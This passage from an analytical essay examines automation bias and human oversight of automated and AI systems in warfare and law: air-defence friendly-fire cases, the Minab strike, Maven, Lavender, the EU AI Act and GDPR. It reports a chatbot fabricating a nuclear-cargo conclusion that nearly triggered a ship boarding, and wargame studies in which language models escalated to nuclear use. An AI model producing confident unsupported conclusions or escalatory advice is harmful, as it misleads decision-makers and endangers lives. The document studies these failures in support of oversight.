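
On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. At the time, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

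The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of people failing to trust a machine that was right. They write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, while the crew reported it as military and descending.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this. The ship's recordings showed that the airliner climbed steadily after take-off and sent a civilian identification code, and that Aegis worked as designed. But Aegis did not label the aircraft as an airliner, and its radar could not distinguish types of aircraft. The crew had classed the contact as unknown and presumably hostile because it came from an airport that Iran's air force also used. A crew member then reported a military identification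 code, which probably came from a fighter on the ground at the same airport.

The crew therefore had correct data on the aircraft's altitude but conflicting evidence about its identity. Fogarty's team thought that stress and fixation had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The crew misread the data under pressure more than they deliberately distrusted the machine. Letting Aegis fire by itself might not have saved the airliner, because the system would have followed whatever rules the crew had set for contacts they presumed hostile.

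The crew launched the missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The captain, who was also directing the fight with the gunboats, had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The crew could see the altitude as a number, but had to compare successive readings to notice that it was rising. A display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending would have made the contradiction obvious without taking extra time.

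### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Air-defence systems have automatic modes because some attacks leave almost no time to decide. A ballistic missile may be visible to a battery for only a few minutes, and several can arrive at once. The US Army's Patriot, like Aegis, can leave identification to the crew, identify targets itself, recommend which ones to shoot, or fire unless someone stops it.

The Army and Navy used the similar Patriot and Aegis systems very differently, according to Kahn and colleagues. Army instructions from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On Aegis ships, several sailors helped identify each contact, even in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warned that identification equipment might be faulty. However, the same manual told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the contact did not send the right signal. Distrust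 of the equipment could therefore make a crew more likely to fire.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the soldiers believed it was heading for them. British investigators found that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed and that Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

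Kahn and colleagues point out that in some of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents that year, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. Training had taught soldiers to react quickly and trust the system. The Defense Science Board, which reviewed the incidents for the Pentagon in 2005, faulted Patriot's software, displays, procedures and operating philosophy. Critics also blamed training that emphasised routine drills over judgment. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews another reason to rely on it.

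Deference and haste reinforced each other in the Tornado case. The crew had about a minute to decide. The British investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But a crew that routinely waited would sometimes wait while a real missile approached. The investigators also criticized training for covering generic threats instead of those specific to Iraq. A crew that knew how likely such a missile was in this war could have better judged whether to use some of that minute to check.

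### The Gettysburg

In December 2024, more than two decades later, a Navy crew made a similar mistake with better equipment. During fighting with Yemen's Houthis, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. It destroyed the first jet, whose crew ejected. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to Defense Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

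A data link that shared the positions of friendly aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had landed, while the two jets appeared as "unknown". Investigators blamed a false belief that the data link and the identification system were working properly. That belief made a missing friendly signal look like evidence of an enemy, when it may only have been an equipment fault.

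The people supervising the ship acted too slowly to limit the damage. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed that a supposed missile was showing as friendly, and a voice on the radio called for the shooting to stop. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, but Air Force Times reports that the officer overseeing the battle gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

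### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report whose conclusion came from a chatbot. The report's readers may not have known this, whereas operators at a radar screen know that they are looking at a machine's output. The CNN article describing the incident, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to the reporters' questions.

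An analyst at Special Operations Command put information about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and circulated it.

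Four sources told CNN that the military planned to intercept the ship. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), only two sources described armed personnel preparing to board, and only two described military aircraft already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the error.

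The analyst made a commission error, but the officials who received the report thought they were trusting a colleague. A standard report implies that a trained person has weighed the sources, so the second use of AI gave the chatbot's guess the authority of a human judgment. General warnings against trusting AI would therefore not have helped the officials.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that poor analysts have always left out their sources. In her view, AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder for anyone to see the source. Marking each AI-generated claim in a report and linking it to the original evidence would reduce this problem without taking much of readers' time. Officials told CNN that the US government has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated claims.

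It is unclear how the officials found the mistake. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts, but Keating writes that CNN's report does not establish this. Officials probably had time to check much earlier, and the haste came more from how people handled the report than from the ship's movements. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres in an hour, so unless it was about to reach port, they would have lost little by spending a few hours reading the original manifest.

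One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about what China would have done. A boarding could have ended with an embarrassed apology or with shooting between two nuclear powers. Either way, the slow human check was clearly worth having, although it came dangerously late.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and attributed the strike to the United States. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, though Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

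The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and by 2018 it had painted walls and play markings. American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

Most of what is known about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its sources include unnamed officials who worked on the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. They said an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. People reviewed the building several more times without updating that database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

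The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its replacement is years late. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* recounts a New York Times report that planners used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. That report is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018, unless the military's images were a little older or the planners missed what they showed.

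The site then entered the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data sources to help staff choose and manage targets. Officials told Bloomberg that the school became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, although the officials couldn't explain why.

AI's role is still disputed. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Pentagon officials insist Maven does not select targets independently. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that this was only his assessment. In October, Pentagon leaders planned to delay the report until after the midterm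 elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

These positions are compatible. Maven could have processed the data as its makers intended, and a person could have approved the strike, while staff relied on Maven for a check it did not perform. If the officials' account is right, this was an omission error. But deference was only part of the cause, because the label was already wrong in the database before Maven processed it. Someone who carefully read only that database would have made the same mistake.

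### Was there time to check 1,000 targets?

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. An article in War on the Rocks calculates that this leaves about 86 seconds for each decision and argues that existing review processes can't work at that pace. The 86-second figure is correct only if the military makes decisions one at a time and makes none of them before the war starts.

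Neither assumption is necessary for fixed targets. If an analyst took half an hour to compare a building with recent satellite images and a public map, checking 1,000 buildings would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. They could also do this weeks earlier, because buildings don't move, and then recheck only those that had changed. The school had been visible from above for about eight years.

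The human bottleneck therefore came largely from staffing and planning. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. In this example, ten people would need a little over six working days to check the whole list, while one would need about three months. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning.

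Commanders could also use an optional procedure, called target vetting, to check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip this on the first day of a campaign, according to The Decoder, but it isn't clear whether Central Command used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

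More reviewers would not necessarily have saved the school, because anyone who looked only at Maven's summary would have seen the same wrong label. Reviewers needed an independent source, such as a recent image, and the authority to remove a target from the list. With both, even a short check might have worked, because a playground is much easier to notice than a subtle error in a radar track.

This reasoning applies less well to moving targets. A missile launcher may leave before an analyst has finished a half-hour check, so delay could let it fire. Planners could review buildings slowly and make hurried decisions only about targets that might escape.

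### Changes to Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. According to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of further Bloomberg reporting, the system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether civilians use a building. Planners also use more public information and must refresh planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

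These changes address the immediate cause, since a comparison with public maps and recent images could well have revealed the school. But Maven can't correct the military's main database, so a wrong label may remain there and mislead anyone who uses the database through another system.

The new warnings may also make people check less. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten civilian buildings with outdated labels, and reviewers working alone catch five. If the software catches eight and reviewers still check the rest with the same skill, they catch one of the remaining two and miss the other. If they stop checking whatever the software leaves unflagged, they miss both, which is still fewer than the five they missed without it. Even with complacent reviewers, fewer errors get through if the software catches more than the reviewers used to catch alone.

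Nobody outside the military knows what share of outdated entries the software and the reviewers each catch. Central Command could estimate this by planting outdated entries in exercises and counting how many each catches, much as Yin and colleagues propose for workplaces.

### Lavender in Gaza

Staff at Minab apparently did not know that the database was wrong, but in Gaza, intelligence officers approved the output of a targeting system they knew made frequent mistakes, according to the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. The system, Lavender, marked people as suspected members of Hamas or another armed group. According to Keating's summary of the magazine's report, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" in the early days of the war, although the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

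The magazine based its April 2024 report on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Such a check catches a mistake only when Lavender has marked a woman. If 100 of every 1,000 marked people are not members of an armed group, and nearly all of those 100 are men, the check misses almost every mistake.

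The Israeli military disputes this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denied using an AI system to identify militants, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Written rules may have required an independent examination that some units skipped under pressure. Independent investigators would need the approval records to establish how often that happened. They couldn't infer it from the number of civilian deaths, because commanders may also have knowingly accepted deaths among people near a correctly identified target.

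If the officers' account is accurate, automation bias explains only part of the problem. The officers knew about Lavender's errors and could approve its choices without overestimating its accuracy. An organisation that accepts a 10% error rate and allows 20 seconds for review has decided how many mistakes it will tolerate. Extra training on the limits of AI would do little unless commanders also changed that decision and gave reviewers more time and evidence.

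### The decisions nobody counts

These cases are known because something went wrong or nearly did, so they don't show how often reviews fail. Most of the systems involved required a person to approve an attack, so a person would have approved most of the mistaken attacks even if reviewers usually caught errors in time.

The Patriot's rate of friendly fire in 2003 depends on what it is measured against. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their targets were friendly. But the Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties and that batteries had probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Compared with those totals, misidentifications that ended in a shootdown were extremely rare. Both measures are fair, but neither measures how many wrong identifications the soldiers caught.

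Successful reviews seldom leave a trace. When an analyst removes a hospital from a target list, journalists have no explosion to investigate. Near misses can also stay secret, and the public knows about the Chinese ship only because people talked to CNN. One source told the network that intelligence agencies had made other AI errors of the same kind.

Hindsight also distorts the known cases. Investigators knew which old note about Minab mattered, but the analyst who wrote it in 2019 may have been one of many people recording changes at thousands of sites. A fair test would require knowing how many similar notes existed and how much work it would have taken to follow them all up.

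Comparing whole campaigns would be better than collecting accidents, but the data are often secret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined American operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased and that there was no evidence the software had reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI had made strikes safer, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the increase, because the campaign may have changed in other ways at the same time. The Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used the software, so outsiders can't compare them with strikes that relied on people alone.

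## Wargames and crisis experiments

There is no record of a nuclear crisis in which modern AI advised the leaders, and nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, explain that strategists have long used wargames because hardly any real data exist for such situations. A game puts people in a simulated crisis, and the discussion afterwards brings out why they acted as they did. Researchers can also rerun the same crisis with one thing changed.

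Wargames and crisis experiments could test whether machines escalate more than people, whether speed causes escalation, and whether a person in the loop prevents it. People often confuse these questions, but the answers could differ. A machine no more aggressive than a general could still start a war by acting before anyone has time to talk. And if machines are more aggressive, a person in the loop might approve their recommendations anyway.

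### A nuclear threat that no person controls

Schwartz and Horowitz studied how people respond to a nuclear threat when no human decides whether to carry it out. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin makes the final decision on whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft.

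Researchers ran the experiment three times. In September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one version. In February 2024, about 1,060 others read milder wording, which no longer stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 members of the UK Parliament read both versions in random order, because a small sample gives more precise results when everyone judges both.

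| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of a Russian nuclear attack if NATO used force | 12 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% either way) |
| Support for using force anyway | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

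In the first experiment, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed using force, compared with 10.9% of those who read about Putin's own threat. But overall support for using force was 42–47%, so many people were prepared to defy either threat.

Both public samples found the automated threat more believable, but only the first was clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down without finding the threat more believable. This doesn't fit well with the theory that automation makes people back down by making a threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that a novel danger would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either.

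Two features of the design probably favoured the automated threat. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which removed the doubt a real rival would have about its opponent's software. The automatic trigger was also slightly broader, since it included deploying strike aircraft as well as using them, and this breadth may explain some of the extra fear of accidents.

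### Why a credible threat can be destabilising

A threat that makes an opponent back down can still make war more likely. Suppose NATO used force in 47 of 100 Estonian crises when Putin controlled the weapons, and in 42 of 100 when a machine did. These figures match the range of public support in the first experiment. If Putin carried out his threat one time in ten, there would be about five nuclear attacks, compared with 42 if the machine always fired, plus any it launched by mistake. Automation would reduce attacks only if Putin would otherwise have fired in more than 89% of the cases where NATO used force.

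The threat in this scenario also protects an invasion. If the threat works, the invader keeps Estonia, and other governments learn that an automated arsenal can help them take territory. NATO might build a similar system. With two such systems facing each other, one false detection could start a war that neither side chose.

Schwartz and Horowitz expected an automated threat to make the public want more military spending, which would hurt Russia in the longer term. An earlier version of their paper, *Out of the Loop* (2025), reports that an automated threat did increase support for military spending, and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, compared with a vague threat that didn't mention nuclear weapons. But it had no such effect compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control. An aggressor who has already decided to make an explicit nuclear threat may therefore provoke little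 additional public backlash by automating it.

### Do machines escalate more than people?

The best-known early simulation with language models had no human players. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had a model govern eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), every model was prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear use, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 not trained on human feedback.

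Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment with a small model from Mistral. Asking it to write down ways to de-escalate before each move cut its average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

The results show that how people set up a model matters a great deal, but they are weaker evidence that the model was safe. Nuclear attacks fell from about six to none, but each setting was tested in only ten games. Even if one game in five still led to nuclear use, there would be about an 11% chance of seeing none in ten games. The scores also didn't measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have looked successful.

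*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares the decisions of people and language models in the same wargame. The 107 human players, who had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds, played in 21 teams. Each team advised the US president during a standoff with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each simulated 80 teams, with the same briefing and the same 21 possible actions.

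GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched the experts on eight. The models were more willing than the experts to escalate in the first half of the game, but showed no clear pattern in the second. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding these to the briefing unexpectedly made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels in 17 more games out of every 100.

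The comparison even depended on whether the models wrote out a discussion between team members before deciding. They were less aggressive than the human teams without a discussion, and writing one made their choices more aggressive and closer to the humans' choices. The simulated discussions were poor, with players who hardly ever disagreed. Describing everyone on a team as a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" also made no significant difference, so a planner can't learn much from such a model about how a particular foreign leader would behave.

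Those models are now old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for use on or near a battlefield. No model made a concession, even when losing.

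All-out nuclear war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a built-in "accident" escalated the lesser step it had chosen. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. Payne describes the models in Lamparth and colleagues' study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, which overstates a mixed result. His own games had no human players.

The rules of Payne's game also encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. A country could therefore win by using nuclear weapons, whereas a real government would have to consider millions of deaths and how much of its country would survive. People who cared only about winning might well have escalated under these rules too.

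Panda and Reddie suggest that training text is another reason for the models' behaviour. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts seldom appear in the public text used to train models. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data.

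When making a single decision, recent models seldom choose to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 76 scenarios about escalation. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

Part of the contrast with Payne's results comes from counting games instead of decisions. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn would add up to about 28% over a game. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games, which is still well above 28%, so the rules and scenarios must also explain part of the contrast.

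Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Two officers who put the same question to the same model could therefore get very different advice. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency within minutes, but consistent answers aren't necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

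The benchmark had no human participants either, so its percentages can't show whether people would escalate less. Its creators say future work should put the same scenarios to experts. Such a study would need many experts, because they can disagree sharply too.

More concrete scenarios seem to produce less dramatic results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of simulations of conflicts such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use tended to occur when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and it usually stayed limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with people, but this is not independent confirmation, because he had drawn on human exercises to design the simulations and had given the model findings from wargames.

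*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland and compares the moves of eight models with what leaders did in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. Unlike wargame players, those leaders faced real consequences, but they were in different crises. If the models escalate more, the difference could be due to the dispute rather than the decision-maker.

Nobody has shown whether people would have escalated less than the newest models in the same situation. The direct comparison with experts used models from 2023 and had mixed results. Lamparth and colleagues also cite research on early American wargames in which replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use, but those programs worked quite differently from language models.

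### Does speed cause escalation?

CSIS describes a fear of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons escalate a clash before anyone can intervene, much as trading programs worsened the flash crash. A wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) provides some evidence for this. Players could choose how much autonomy to give each of their autonomous systems, and the systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

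The RAND researchers also expect machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. If a captain turns a ship away to show restraint, an enemy program may treat the turn as just another manoeuvre. Speed would make this worse, because the program might fire before a person could explain what the turn meant. It would then be hard to tell whether speed or misreading caused the escalation, since a slower machine might also have misread the signal, and a fast one that interpreted it correctly might have held its fire.

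A single exploratory game can reveal a danger that planners had overlooked, but it can't show how likely the danger is. Suppose half of such games escalate without fast machines, and three-quarters would escalate with them if speed is dangerous. Someone who started out 50% confident that speed is dangerous and then saw one game with fast machines escalate should be only about 60% confident. Game designers also have to assume how future weapons will behave, and different assumptions might have produced a different result.

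To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to run the game many times with the same machines and change only how long the machines wait before acting. The RAND researchers called for more wargames with other scenarios.

Some of Payne's games had deadlines, so they seem to offer evidence about the effects of speed. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one. A model that looks restrained in one test can evidently be very aggressive in another.

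However, these deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time for each decision. The models went through the same stages of reasoning on every turn, even near the end. A deadline meant that a losing side would soon have no chance to recover, and that nobody could retaliate after the last turn. Real crises rarely have such a cutoff. The scenarios with deadlines also described different crises from those without, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

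The closest real equivalent is a leader who believes that waiting means certain defeat, for example because an attack is about to destroy the country's missiles. Payne's results suggest that such a belief could make a model's advice much more aggressive, but they don't show that giving the model or its human reviewer another ten minutes would help.

### Does a person in the loop prevent escalation?

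Of the three questions, researchers have tested this one the least:

| Study | Do machines escalate more than people? | Does speed cause escalation? | Does a person in the loop prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Not tested | Suggestive, from one game | Players chose how autonomous their systems were |
| Rivera and colleagues | No human players | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Tested with older models | Not tested | Teams chose a weapon's autonomy, with no effect on later events |
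| Payne | No human players | Tested deadlines, not decision time | Not tested |
| Jensen and colleagues | No human participants | Not tested | Not tested |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | Not tested | Not tested | Tested only how people react to an automated threat |

In Lamparth and colleagues' game, teams recommended whether to let a new AI weapon fire by itself, use it only to pick targets, or not use it at all. Every team then heard that the weapon had malfunctioned and killed members of China's maritime militia, so a team that had refused to use the weapon faced the same crisis as one that had let it fire freely. The game therefore measured how teams responded to an accident, but not whether keeping a person in the loop would have prevented it.

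The wargame produced some evidence on how people decide when to give up control. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed their recommendations in response. The human teams tended to do the same, but there were so few teams that this could have been chance. If accuracy really had little effect on the human teams, that is worrying, because it should matter a lot when deciding whether a weapon may fire by itself.

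Players in RAND's wargame used the autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. People who control such settings may therefore increase autonomy at the most dangerous moment to frighten the enemy, even if they think a slower human decision would be safer.

AI's more immediate role is as an adviser. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Most of the simulations with language models have the model make the decisions, so they leave out the person who would receive its advice.

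In Tao's survey about a false warning of attack, described earlier, a person decided whether to launch. The AI recommended a nuclear strike, so a system that acted on its own advice would have launched every time. Fewer than a third of the people who had seen the AI perform reliably launched, so keeping a person in the loop prevented about two-thirds of the automatic launches. But these people still launched more than three times as often as people without the AI's advice.

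A fairer experiment would include real attacks as well as false alarms, and count the harm from both. Researchers would give every team the same AI and the same crisis, then randomly assign each team to have a person in, on or out of the loop. They could also vary the time available, to find out when a human decision comes too late to be useful.

Such an experiment would need far more players than usual. Suppose human approval cut the share of games that escalate from 30% to 15%. Researchers would need about 120 teams for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level. Comparing two arrangements would take roughly 1,200 people in teams of five, while Lamparth and colleagues had 107 people. Panda and Reddie propose using language models to write scenarios, answer players' requests for information and analyse the notes afterwards. That would make games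 with human players cheaper to run, though finding enough experts would still be difficult.

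## What laws and military policies ask of the human reviewer

Governments have written rules for human reviewers without waiting for such experiments. Each rule depends on an assumption about what a person can do. For instance, requiring human approval for every decision is useful only if the reviewer has the time and information to recognise a bad one.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Suppliers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

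For most high-risk systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. The overseer can be on the loop, and the article seems to leave room for selective automation. It also sets no minimum time for a review. An employer could give a reviewer a clear screen, a day's training and 360 cases an hour, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether ten seconds a case is enough for effective oversight.

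Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. The supplier must make overseers aware of it, but the organisation using the system controls many of its causes, such as workload and staffing. A separate article requires that organisation to choose competent overseers and support them. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities can easily enforce a duty of awareness, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly.

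The evidence that raising awareness reduces automation bias is modest, since the training Skitka tested reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A rule could instead require reviewers to meet a performance standard, such as catching a certain share of planted errors.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, and requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of false matches. Both will accept only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but close to 20% if they make mistakes because the two faces look alike. EU or national law can waive the second check if legislators consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

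None of this is in force yet. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now apply to standalone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

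### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

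Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which could let a company avoid the rule by having a clerk click "approve". Guidance from European data protection authorities therefore requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person signs the final decision.

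### Do oversight rules make flawed tools look safe?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others required that officials be free to override the algorithm, or that human input be "meaningful", for example by requiring officials to understand how the algorithm works.

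Green argued that people generally can't do what these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all.

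Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Agencies should bear this burden of proof because most judges in the bail records did worse than the algorithm they were free to overrule. But a few did better, and the fact-checkers improved on GPT-4o's results when they decided only the cases where its answers were uncertain. Green's objection therefore applies most strongly to agencies that add a reviewer without testing what the reviewer achieves.

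Defenders of human review reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Someone refused a disability benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can understand them and change the decision. Being heard can matter to their dignity even if the refusal stands. They also need someone who must give reasons for the decision and be accountable for those reasons. Studies that count right and wrong decisions do not measure any of this.

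The reply is a much stronger argument for a real hearing than for a signature on every file, because an official who approves a refusal in ten seconds has not listened to anyone. A well-staffed appeals office would serve these purposes better and would need to examine only disputed cases.

Appeals can't replace all checking, because people may not know that a decision is wrong. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, largely without an official checking the result. Many people paid money they did not owe, and in 2020 the government announced refunds for 470,000 debts worth A$721 million. A careful official who examined a small sample could have seen that averaging gives false results for anyone with irregular work.

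### The person who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that an operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She compared the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her main cases were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

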